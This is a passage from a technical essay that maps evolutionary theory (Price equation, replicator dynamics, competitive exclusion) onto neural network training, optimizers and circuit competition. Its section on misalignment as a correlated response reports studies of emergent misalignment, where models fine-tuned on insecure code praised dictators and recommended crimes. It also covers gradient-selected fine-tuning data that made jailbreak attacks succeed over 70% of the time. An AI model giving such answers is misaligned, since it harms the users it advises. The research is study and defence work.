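| 0.04 | Stays the same | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | Rises | 0 |
| 0.06 | Rises too fast | Impossible, since W would be −0.01 |

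An engineer who lowers the learning rate must add more noise, because a narrower lineage is a smaller sample of the population. The learning rate cannot rise by more than μ² in one generation.

Grimmer criticizes Whitelam and colleagues for taking their noise from physics, where β is an inverse temperature, and points out that a falling learning rate would require the temperature or the mutation rate to change on a schedule. The point about schedules is fair, but the equation does not depend on the physics, because the model with two offspring gives the same equation with β as the strength of selection.

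Lineages also represent their population accurately only when they are weighted by fitness. Suppose k = 1, μ² = 0.01 and every lineage keeps a variance of 0.01. Over many generations, the centres of the lineages spread out to a variance of about 0.50. If we counted all the lineages equally, their combined variance would be 0.51. The actual population has a variance of only about 0.105, because lineages that spend a long time at high loss leave few descendants.

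This is the difference described earlier between Langevin dynamics and the replicator–mutator equation. Each lineage follows noisy gradient descent, while the reweighted collection of lineages follows mutation and selection. A single training run can correspond to at most one lineage, and repeating the run many times would not reproduce the population if the results were counted equally.

### Which optimizers qualify

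Grimmer uses the construction to determine which training algorithms are faithful simulations of evolution. An algorithm has to meet three conditions:

- Its noise must satisfy the noise relation for a fixed mutation rate.
- The loss must be approximately quadratic across the width of the lineage. In the simplest version, the learning rate times the curvature must also be much less than one.
- The metric for a step must not depend on the gradient or curvature at the lineage's current position, except at the start. The modeller has to decide how to divide the population before picking the part to follow, and so before knowing where that part is.

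Stochastic gradient descent meets Grimmer's conditions if engineers add the required noise. With that noise, several methods with more complicated metrics also meet them, including Shampoo and K-FAC, which approximate the natural gradient, and BFGS, which approximates Newton's method. Many of these methods must use the metric from the previous step to meet the last condition. None of these algorithms normally includes the required noise, so Grimmer's result applies to modified versions, not the standard ones.

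The noise relation might seem to admit ordinary gradient descent without any noise. If μ² is zero and the learning rate is constant, W is zero too. But this simple form of the relation ignores the variation that selection removes. For a weight with curvature k, Grimmer's full relation is

W = μ² − V′ + V/(1 + kV)

For two weights with curvatures of 1 and 10 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, selection removes a variance of about 0.0001 from the first weight and 0.0009 from the second in each generation. Mutation has to replace at least the larger amount. Because mutation is equally strong in both directions, it adds about 0.0008 more variance to the first weight than selection removes, and this excess becomes drift. Gradient descent with a single learning rate for both weights can therefore match a lineage only if there is noise in the flatter direction. Drift could vanish in both directions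 only with a metric close to 1/√k, where k is the curvature, which a large population reaches by itself.

### Changing Adam

Adam needs more changes, mainly because its momentum keeps moving the parameters in the direction of past gradients even when the current gradient is zero. A population cannot move systematically in any direction without selection. Grimmer therefore replaces the momentum with extra variance in the direction of past gradients. The extra variance makes the lineage respond more strongly to selection in that direction but does not move the lineage by itself.

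To compare the two, suppose that the average of past performance gradients is (1, 0), that this average gets a weight of 0.9 in the update, and that the diagonal metric is 0.1 for both weights. Without noise, the steps are:

| Current gradient | Adam | Grimmer's version |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.09, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) |
| (0, 0) | (0.09, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |

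Adam and Grimmer's version agree if the current gradient matches the past ones. If the gradient reverses, Adam keeps moving in the old direction for a while, but Grimmer's version turns back immediately at full speed. Grimmer also removes the current gradient from the running average that determines the metric, and adds noise that satisfies the noise relation. If the metric changes faster than the mutation rate allows, the program temporarily raises the mutation rate and warns the user.

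The only experiment uses the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two variables and a narrow, curved ridge leading to the optimum. Because the curvature across the ridge is high, Grimmer's conditions limit gradient descent to a learning rate of 0.000003, at which it mostly wandered at random. Both Adam with simple noise and Grimmer's version overcame this problem.

Grimmer's version of Adam multiplies the momentum term by a factor that depends on how well the current gradient agrees with past ones. In standard Adam, this factor is always 1. In the experiment, it had a mean of 0.91 but a standard deviation of 28, so at some steps it must have greatly enlarged or reversed the momentum. The changes to Adam may therefore not be as minor as Grimmer describes, but a test with two variables cannot show whether they would cause problems in a neural network.

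### Why minibatch noise is different

In all of these models, noise in the weights comes from mutation, drift, or testing too few mutants, whereas minibatch noise comes from the choice of training examples. A step with learning rate η and B randomly drawn examples has noise with covariance η²C(θ)/B, where C(θ) is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients at the current weights θ. This noise changes as the weights change, and it disappears if all the examples have the same gradient.

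Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, θ. One training example has input 1 and target 1, and the other has input 3 and target 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the slopes for the two examples are θ − 1 and 9(θ − 1). If each minibatch contains one example, the standard deviation of the slope is 4 at θ = 2, 0.4 at θ = 1.1 and zero at θ = 1, where the network fits both examples perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent therefore leaves the weight at 1 once it gets there, whereas mutation would go on changing it.

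Minibatch noise is also missing from many directions. With 50,000 training examples, C(θ) can have nonzero variance in at most 49,999 directions, so a network with a million weights has no minibatch noise in at least 950,000 directions at any given step. For instance, no example ever changes a weight attached to an input that is always zero in the training data. Under mutation with μ² = 0.0001, the same weight would drift at random and have a variance of 1 after 10,000 generations.

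Where the noise does not vanish, its strength may depend on the curvature. Under log loss, if the model's probabilities match the data, the covariance of the gradients equals the curvature. Noise is then strongest in the steepest directions, and its effect nearly cancels that of the stronger pull towards the optimum. The final variance is η/(B(2 − ηk)), which hardly depends on k when the learning rate is small:

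| Process | Final variance, k = 1 | Final variance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator–mutator, D = 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Langevin, D = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Minibatch noise under log loss, η = 0.01, B = 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0053 |
| Minibatch noise when the network fits every example | 0 | 0 |

We could choose D to make one of the first two processes match the third row at one curvature, but that process would then not match it at the other.

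The difference remains when the steps are shorter. In the model of Whitelam and colleagues, halving μ² at fixed β halves the learning rate. The network then needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance, but each step has half the noise variance, so the total noise variance is unchanged. Halving the learning rate in stochastic gradient descent also doubles the number of steps, but it cuts the noise variance of each step to a quarter, so the total falls by half. As the steps get shorter, the mutation model approaches Langevin dynamics, while stochastic gradient descent approaches gradient descent without noise.

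Many training programs also shuffle the examples and use each one once before repeating any, which makes successive errors partly cancel. In the earlier toy network with targets of 2 and 4, a weight at 3 moves to 2.9 after the first example and back to 3.01 after the second, with a learning rate of 0.1. Successive mutations are independent, so they do not cancel in this way.

The closest biological counterpart of a minibatch is a changing environment. Grimmer allows the fitness function to vary between generations, and this variation makes the gradient stochastic. Drift is a separate term in the same equation. Kucharavy and colleagues likewise compare their algorithm with gradient descent on the same minibatch, so their theorem assumes the minibatch noise rather than deriving it from mutation. Both results match evolution to gradient descent on a fluctuating loss, and the fluctuations have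 to come from the data.

It is less clear how much the mismatch affects a network's performance. Kucharavy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues as evidence that minibatch noise helps networks generalize but that its distribution matters little. If that holds widely, a mutation model might predict performance on new data reasonably well even with the wrong noise distribution. It would still mispredict individual weights, such as the unused weight that mutation changes but training does not.

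## Predicting how one property of a network changes during training

People who train networks want to know things like whether a network will become more accurate or more likely to give dangerous advice, and rarely care about individual weights. The Price equation applies to any measurable property of a population's members, so it can describe how such a property changes while training improves something else.

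Let x(θ) be a number that we can calculate from the weights, such as the log probability that a language model gives to a particular answer. If x is differentiable, the chain rule gives its rate of change:

dx/dt = Σ (∂x/∂θᵢ)(dθᵢ/dt) = ∇x · dθ/dt

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely short steps, the weights move at the rate dθ/dt = ∇U. Therefore

dx/dt = ∇x · ∇U

This inner product is the neural tangent covariance of x and U. It is positive if the weight changes that improve performance also raise x, negative if they lower x, and zero if the two gradients are at right angles. When x is U itself, the covariance equals |∇U|², the counterpart of the variance in fitness, which gives the rate at which selection raises mean fitness.

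### When the inner product is a covariance

A single network has only one value of x and one value of U, so calling this quantity a covariance needs some justification. The imagined mutants from earlier sections provide it. Suppose each mutant has weights θ + δ, where the components of δ are independent and have mean zero and variance σ². If the mutations are small, x changes by about ∇x·δ and U by about ∇U·δ, so across the mutants

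Cov(x, U) ≈ ∇xᵀ E(δδᵀ) ∇U = σ² ∇x · ∇U

If mutants are scattered around a network with small, independent variations of variance σ² in each parameter, and their relative fitness is 1 + β(U − Ū), then Price's selection term for a property x is βCov(x, U), or about βσ²∇x·∇U. A gradient step on U with learning rate βσ² changes x by about the same amount. The neural tangent covariance, ∇x·∇U, is therefore approximately the mutants' selection term divided by the learning rate.

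The approximation gets worse as the cloud gets wider. For the earlier performance function U = −(θ₁² + 10θ₂²)/2 and the property x = θ₁², the gradients of x and U at the point (1, 1) are (2, 0) and (−1, −10), so their inner product is −2. With normally distributed mutations, the exact covariance between x and U is −2σ² − σ⁴. Dividing by σ² gives −2.01 when σ is 0.1 but −3 when σ is 1.

A researcher could estimate the inner product by making real mutants and recording x and U for each. This would be much slower than calculating the two gradients, because the correlation between x and U across small mutations equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which can be tiny in a large network. Distinguishing a cosine of 0.02 from zero would take about 10,000 mutants.

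### Correlated response

Breeders who select for one trait often change others too, because the same genes affect several traits. Biologists call these changes correlated responses. Similarly, training a network to improve one property can change others that depend on the same weights.

Suppose a network has two weights and two properties. Property a has gradient (1, 0.5), property b has gradient (0.5, −1), and performance depends only on a, so ∇U = (1, 0.5). Under plain gradient descent, b changes at the rate 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. With a metric M, the rate becomes ∇bᵀM∇U, which need not be zero:

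| Update | Diagonal of M | Rate of change of a | Rate of change of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1, 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Second weight moves less easily | 1, 0.1 | 1.025 | 0.45 |
| First weight moves less easily | 0.1, 1 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Adam, first step | 1, 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

On its first step, Adam divides each slope by its absolute value, so both weights move equally far and b falls. All four updates have the same objective, but b can rise, fall or stay the same depending on the update. The by-products of training therefore depend on the optimizer as well as the loss.

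Lande's equation makes the same calculation for many traits at once. Here, the gradients of a and b are the rows of a matrix J, and JMJᵀ replaces the traits' covariance matrix. With the metric in the second row of the table, JMJᵀ has diagonal entries of 1.025 and 0.35, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.45. Performance has a slope of 1 on a and 0 on b, so the first column of JMJᵀ gives the rates of change of a and b, which are 1.025 and 0.45.

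If the properties are a network's outputs on different inputs and M is the identity matrix, JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) extends the theory of this kernel from gradient descent to Adam, which has a different kernel because it uses a different metric.

### How one training example affects another

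Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses the kernel to predict how one training step on one example changes a classifier's answer to another. For a short step, the change in the log probabilities is

Δ log p ≈ −ηAKG

G is the classifier's prediction on the training example minus the correct answer, so it shrinks as the classifier learns that example. K is the neural tangent kernel between the two examples, and it converts G into a change in each logit of the second example. A subtracts the average change, weighting each answer by its current probability. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if the change in its logit is above average, just as a type spreads under the replicator equation only if its fitness is above average.

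Ren tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. After a training step on an image of a 4, the network gave "4" a higher probability when shown a 9, but its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. The kernel changed considerably in size during training, but after about 30 passes through the data, the ranking of which digits influenced each other most was fairly stable.

Even when the kernel is stable, the influence of other examples can fade because G changes. In artificial data with three classes, Ren tracked a network's prediction for an example with a misleading label. The prediction first moved towards the answer that fitted similar examples, then turned towards the example's own label. The similar examples had a strong influence at first, but it weakened once the network had learned them.

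Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same decomposition to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on new data. They hypothesize that it could explain some false answers, because training on the answer to question B may also make the model more likely to use B's phrases or facts when it answers question A. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence between examples was roughly stable during fine-tuning.

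They also describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training lowers an answer's probability. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training lowers the log probability of the third by changing the logits directly. In units of the learning rate, the logits change by 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. The average of these changes, weighted by probability, is 0.44, and subtracting it from each gives changes in log probability of +0.26, −0.24 and −1.34. The second answer becomes less likely even though training did not target it, and the answer that was already most likely becomes more so.

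Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain why direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, can make even the preferred answers less likely. This can happen when the answers come from a source other than the model and training goes on too long. The example above covers only the push against the rejected answer, but the method also pushes up the probability of the preferred one.

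### How far ahead the formula can predict

The neural tangent covariance is a rate at one moment, and it can change as soon as the weights move. Suppose we add θ₁² to property b, so that b = 0.5θ₁ − θ₂ + θ₁², and start at (0, 0). The gradient of b there is still (0.5, −1), so the neural tangent covariance under plain gradient descent on a is still zero. But one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.05), which raises b by 0.01 and its rate of change to 0.2. After ten steps, a has risen by 1.25 and b by 1.

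Other parts of the update also affect x. Momentum, which Ren's analysis leaves out, can keep changing x after x's covariance with U has fallen to zero. Weight decay changes x at the rate −λ∇x·θ. Minibatch noise can shift the average of a curved property even where its gradient is zero. For instance, if a weight starts at zero, noise makes its square positive on average.

Long-range predictions are more reliable when the gradients of the outputs, and therefore the kernel, hardly change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* tested this on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning with suitable prompts often behaved this way. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning need not behave this way, but that engineers can encourage it by penalizing distance from the original weights. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent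 Kernel* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 1,024 film reviews, and the kernel became better aligned with the correct answers during training, a change that a kernel calculated at the start would not capture.

The formula also requires a property that we can express as a differentiable number. We can't differentiate honesty itself, so we can use the log probability of particular honest answers instead. The results depend on how well those answers represent honesty.

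### Misalignment as a correlated response

Fine-tuning can have by-products that matter far more than the behaviour it trains. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, summarizes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this phenomenon emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Most of this wider misalignment disappeared when the training prompts said that the insecure code was for a security course.

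This looks like a correlated response, in which training raises the probability of insecure code and the probability of other harmful answers rises with it. Determining whether the gradients were aligned when training began requires measuring their inner product, because their alignment can't be inferred from these rates.

Nadaf did so in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights. The rate of misaligned answers was zero at the start and has no useful gradient, so Nadaf used a margin instead, defined as the log probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer. The inner product of the margin's gradient with Adam's first step is the neural tangent covariance under Adam's metric. The table gives the cosine between this gradient and the first step for different training data.

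| Direction in weight space | Average cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code for educational use | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with mismatched prompts | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version did in 69% of the 75 prompt groups. This supports the idea that the stated purpose of the code affects the by-product from the start. But the difference was only about 7% of the level common to both, and ordinary chat had a larger cosine than either. A positive inner product with this margin therefore does not show that a dataset will make a model misaligned.

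Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on both versions of the code. The first-step measurements predicted which prompts' margins would rise most, with a correlation of about 0.8 from step 20 to step 375. But the measurement for one version predicted the other's results nearly as well, so it mainly identified prompts whose margins move easily. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the educational version, the reverse of the usual pattern. The average margin rose by 35 to 40 in both cases, but it started at about −79, so the model would still have favoured the aligned answers on average.

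The first training step also differs from the total change in weights. Nadaf examined three finished models that were clearly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Their total weight changes had cosines of 0.0028 to 0.0037 with the margin gradient measured at the start, about a fifth to a seventh of the cosine for the first step on insecure code. The different training data weaken this comparison, but most of the movement in these models was not along that initial gradient.

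### Using gradients to select training data

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of individual training examples with those of harmful answers. They used compressed gradients from the last four blocks of two models already fine-tuned on insecure code. If we pick one insecure and one secure example at random, the insecure example's gradient is closer to those of the harmful answers with probability 0.604 in the Qwen model and 0.865 in the Mistral model (chance is 0.5). Because both models were already misaligned, we cannot tell from these figures whether the similarity existed before fine-tuning.

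A more direct test is to choose training examples by their gradients and then measure the side effects of training on them. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients were close to those of harmful answers and far from those of safe ones. Attacks designed to make the model comply with harmful requests then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

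Reddy and colleagues did the reverse. They took a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples and removed the 20% whose gradients were most aligned with unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset, and largely preserved the models' other abilities. These two experiments are the best evidence here for predicting by-products from gradients, because the researchers used the gradients to choose the data and the by-product changed in the expected direction. However, they concern resistance to attacks, not emergent misalignment.

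A third comparison of gradients is harder to interpret. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients from insecure code and its educational version after subtracting the average gradient, which removes whatever the two have in common. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average they point in exactly opposite directions. After this subtraction, Giordani found that the gradients were often at right angles or in opposite directions, even though the model had to write the same code. The result agrees with Nadaf's finding that the purpose of the code matters, but it does not show that the two kinds of training move the weights in opposite directions overall. Giordani also did not compare either training set with harmful answers to other questions.

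### Indirect evidence and competing explanations

Other studies measured activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers, instead of gradients. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that, in all twelve settings tested, fine-tuned models were less likely to give misaligned answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were far from those of the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions.

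Activations are related to gradients, but they are only part of the calculation. For one layer and one word, the gradient is the product of the activations h entering the layer and the slopes e of the chosen quantity with respect to the layer's outputs. The inner product of two such gradients is

(h₁ · h₂)(e₁ · e₂)

Similar activations make the first factor large. The second factor can still be zero or negative, so two prompts with similar activations need not have a positive correlated response.

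The timing of emergent misalignment is also difficult to explain from the initial gradient alone. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. It appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Gradients usually shrink as a model finishes learning a task, so under plain gradient descent the log-odds of a misaligned answer should rise more slowly just when the misalignment appears. Adam partly compensates for smaller gradients, which could keep the log-odds rising. A steady rise in log-odds can look like a late change in probability, because a rise from −8 to −4 takes the probability only from 0.03% to 1.8%, while a further rise to 0 takes it to 50%.

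Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but that this was mostly due to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores for the same answers can change substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that the reason narrow training has such broad effects is still contested.

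To first order, every by-product of gradient training is a correlated response, whatever causes the gradients to align, so calling the spread a correlated response does not settle that dispute. Nadaf proposes that the model already represents what kind of author is speaking and uses this representation in many domains, so training on bad code changes its behaviour elsewhere. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed a more general ability to play a bad character.

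Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had almost no effect, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. In the formula, this sets the metric to zero in those directions. Removing them can prevent a correlated response only if they contribute most of the inner product, and here they evidently did not.

Changing the prompt can also weaken the link, because it changes the gradient of the trained behaviour. Nadaf tested inoculation, which adds a framing that makes the bad behaviour in the training data unsurprising. This reduced the inner product at the first step by slightly more than the difference in inner product between insecure and educational code. A scrambled framing of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not finish this training run, so we don't know whether the final model would have been less misaligned.

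## How gradient descent can make circuits grow like competing populations

The neural tangent covariance gives the rate at which a property of a network changes, but it doesn't identify which circuits cause the change. Several circuits may contribute to the same output, and training may strengthen some more than others. To treat circuits as a population, we need a measure of their size to use in place of frequency. In a network with two layers of weights, we can use the product of a circuit's weights. Under gradient descent, this product can grow in proportion to its current size, as a reproducing population does.

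### Why layered weights grow multiplicatively

Suppose a circuit passes a signal through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second. The circuit multiplies the signal by s = ab, which we can call its strength. Changing a has a large effect on s if b is large and almost none if b is near zero, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. If F is the slope of performance with respect to s, gradient flow gives

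da/dt = Fb and db/dt = Fa

ds/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = F(a² + b²)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² is 2s. The strength then grows at the rate

ds/dt = 2Fs

A circuit that is twice as strong gains strength twice as fast, and one with zero strength stays at zero, just as a type absent from a population stays absent under the replicator equation. If the strength were a single weight, it would grow at rate F regardless of its size.

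*Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) proves a general version of this result. If w = u²/4, gradient flow on u makes w follow a multiplicative rule called the exponentiated gradient update. If the values of w must also sum to one, the rule becomes the replicator equation, with the slope of performance as fitness. For the squared-weight case, the paper cites Akin's 1979 book on the geometry of population genetics.

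The equivalence is exact only in continuous time. In a finite step with ηF = 0.1, gradient descent multiplies a and b by 1.1 each, and therefore s by 1.21, while the exponentiated update multiplies s by about 1.221.

### Two circuits and one error

Now suppose that several circuits contribute to one output, Σcᵢsᵢ, whose target is 1. The constant cᵢ is the circuit's efficiency, meaning the output it produces per unit of strength. The remaining error is e = 1 − Σcᵢsᵢ, and the loss is e²/2. The slope of performance with respect to sᵢ is then cᵢe, and with weight decay of strength λ,

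dsᵢ/dt = 2sᵢ(cᵢe − λ)

The error acts as a shared food supply. When any circuit grows, e falls and every circuit grows more slowly.

Let qᵢ be circuit i's share of the total strength, and let c̄ be the mean efficiency weighted by these shares. The shares follow the replicator equation, with each circuit's growth rate as its fitness:

dqᵢ/dt = 2e qᵢ(cᵢ − c̄)

Weight decay drops out because it shrinks all the circuits at the same rate. Multiplying by cᵢ and summing gives

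dc̄/dt = 2e Var(c)

This is an exact Price equation for a single network under ordinary gradient flow. The right-hand side is the covariance between efficiency and growth rate, and the transmission term is zero because each circuit keeps its efficiency. Unlike the imagined mutants, the circuits exist in the network, and we can calculate their fitness from the loss.

Suppose the first circuit has an efficiency of 1 and a starting strength of 0.01, and the second has an efficiency of 0.8 and a starting strength of 0.03. Without weight decay, the first grows by a factor of about 47 and the second by a factor of about 22. Training then stops because their outputs, 0.47 and 0.53, add up to the target. The first circuit grows faster, but the error e reaches zero before the first circuit can overcome the second's head start. The mean efficiency rises only from 0.85 to 0.88. The circuits still differ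 in efficiency at the end, but selection cannot act on that difference when e is zero.

Selection can even favour the less efficient circuit if the output starts above the target. With starting strengths of 1 and 3, the output is 3.4 and e is −2.4, so both circuits shrink. The first circuit is more efficient, so it shrinks faster, and its share of the output falls from 29% to 24%.

### Weight decay and exclusion

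With weight decay, the error cannot reach zero, because circuits need some error to offset the decay. The table compares the same two circuits with and without decay of λ = 0.05.

| Time | First circuit's output, no decay | Second circuit's output, no decay | First circuit's output, with decay | Second circuit's output, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
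| 50 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The first circuit can maintain itself as long as the error is at least 0.05, but the second needs an error of 0.0625. The first therefore keeps growing until the error is too small to support the second. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. It happens here for any positive λ below 1, but slowly when λ is small. With λ = 0.05, the second circuit eventually halves every 35 units of time, but with λ = 0.001 each halving takes about 1,700 units, and a real training run might end first. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a large weight decay of 0.5 in experiments on modular addition where most of the competing circuits disappeared.

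The penalty from decay can also explain the exclusion. Decay adds λ(a² + b²)/2 to the loss for each circuit, which equals λ times the circuit's strength s when a = b. Training therefore minimizes the error plus a penalty proportional to total strength, and the penalty for producing a given output is smallest when only the most efficient circuit is used. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (2026) traces the discovery of this kind of penalty to a 1998 proof by Grandvalet.

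Exclusion in this model requires both weight decay and multiplicative growth. If each circuit's strength s were a single weight, the decay penalty would be λs²/2, which is very small for a weak circuit. With λ = 0.05, the outputs would then settle at 0.59 and 0.38 from any starting strengths, and both circuits would survive.

Decay can still affect the result of training after it is switched off. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove this for a wide class of networks whose effective weights are functions of the trained weights, and report experiments in which switching decay off partway through training improved performance on new data. In the two-circuit model, if the engineer switches decay off at time 100, the error falls to zero and the outputs settle at 0.88 and 0.12, compared with 0.47 and 0.53 without any decay.

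We cannot tell from a circuit's success in this competition whether it represents a target, such as the exit or the green door in the earlier maze example. Success depends on efficiency, which is output per unit of strength and varies with details such as the units of the input. If an engineer doubled the numbers entering the second circuit, its efficiency would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 and it would exclude the first, even though it computed nothing new.

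### Deep linear networks

The mathematics of multiplicative growth comes largely from deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, divide what such a network learns into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and the training data determine how strong the link should be. If a mode's target strength is S and its current strength is u, then for a network with two layers of weights and suitable starting weights,

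du/dt = 2u(S − u)

in suitable units of time. This is logistic growth, the standard model of a population with limited resources. A mode grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off at S. If two modes start at 0.001 and have targets of 2 and 1, the stronger is half learned at time 1.9 and the weaker at 3.5.

Multiplicative growth alone does not make modes compete. Each mode has its own error, S − u, so neither excludes the other, like populations on separate islands. Modes compete when the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes to learn. Saxe and colleagues show that the network then keeps only the strongest modes, as many as it has hidden units, because every other resting point is unstable.

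Their formula assumes the modes start out separate, but it was also a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights. A network with nonlinear units learned the same task in a similar way, though according to the paper this probably depends on the problem. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds minibatch noise to a six-layer linear network. The modes still appeared in stages, but took longer to learn.

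Adding layers changes how circuits compete. A growth law in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025) implies that, for the same slope of the loss, a mode made from N balanced layers grows at a rate proportional to its strength raised to the power 2 − 2/N. The power is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, so growth is exactly proportional to strength only with two layers. With more layers, a stronger circuit also grows faster per unit of strength, so a head start matters more.

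In the two-circuit example with three layers, s = a³ and

dsᵢ/dt = 3sᵢ(cᵢe·sᵢ^(1/3) − λ)

From the same starting strengths, the less efficient circuit now grows faster from the beginning. Without decay, it ends up supplying 0.84 of the output and the more efficient one 0.16, and the mean efficiency falls from 0.85 to 0.83. With λ = 0.05, decay then eliminates the more efficient circuit, so we cannot assume that decay selects the most efficient circuit in a deep network. The standard theory is also harder to apply here. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* notes that products of more than two weights with decay fall outside the mirror-flow framework, the continuous form of mirror descent that Jacobs and colleagues use.

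### The scale of the starting weights

Even without decay, the more efficient circuit can end up producing nearly all the output if all the weights start very small, because both circuits then grow for longer before they eliminate the error. If the starting strengths in the two-layer example were a million times smaller, 0.00000001 and 0.00000003, the final outputs would be 0.94 and 0.06. But reducing the second circuit's output by another factor of ten would require starting strengths about 100,000 times smaller still.

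Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, prove a more general result for linear regression with squared weights. When many solutions fit the training data, gradient flow from very small weights approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to use few inputs. From very large weights, it approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which tends to use many inputs. Reaching the first limit takes exponentially small starting weights, while moderately large ones are enough for the second. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers struggled to observe the small-weight limit in experiments.

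The difference affects how well the network performs on new data. If the correct answer depends on only r of the d inputs, the small-weight solution needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r log d. The large-weight solution fits the training data just as well but needs a number of examples proportional to d.

With large starting weights, the circuits hardly change. Suppose the two circuits start with strengths of 100 and 300, and each has an opposing copy that cancels its output. Training then produces the target by changing each strength by less than 0.2%. Because the strengths are almost constant, each circuit's net output grows at a nearly constant rate for a given error, as a single weight would. The outputs end at 0.34 and 0.66, so the second circuit keeps most of its initial advantage. This is the kernel regime, where the neural tangent kernel stays nearly constant and the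 competition between circuits largely disappears.

### The neural race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extends the theory of linear networks to circuits that handle more than one task. Its gated networks switch linear pathways on or off for each example, which lets the whole network compute nonlinear functions. In the main test, a network receives data from one of M sources and must send the answer to one of M destinations, so there are M² possible routes. It could learn a separate pathway for each route, or use one hidden layer for all of them.

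Shared weights learn faster because they receive gradients from many routes at once. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen calculated learning speeds for different amounts of sharing and concluded that the most widely shared pathways in a network will dominate. In simulations with ten sources and ten destinations, this happened reliably once training included about 40% of the routes. The network then also performed well on untrained routes. Tests with rotated and permuted versions of MNIST digits and CIFAR images gave a similar result. With large starting weights, the networks still learned the trained routes but failed on the others.

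"Race" is a good description because the fastest pathway reduces the error before the others have grown much. The slower pathways then stop growing but remain in the network, as in the two-circuit model without decay. A shared pathway can grow faster and win because it is useful more often, regardless of how well it performs any single task.

This approach is limited because the researchers chose the gates in advance, while an ordinary network has to learn which units respond to which inputs. For one simple logical task, a suitable gated network learned at almost the same rate as a ReLU network, whose units output zero whenever their summed input is negative. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) continues this work by using modules built from linear networks to study learning in ReLU networks.

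### Circuits that share weights or start unbalanced

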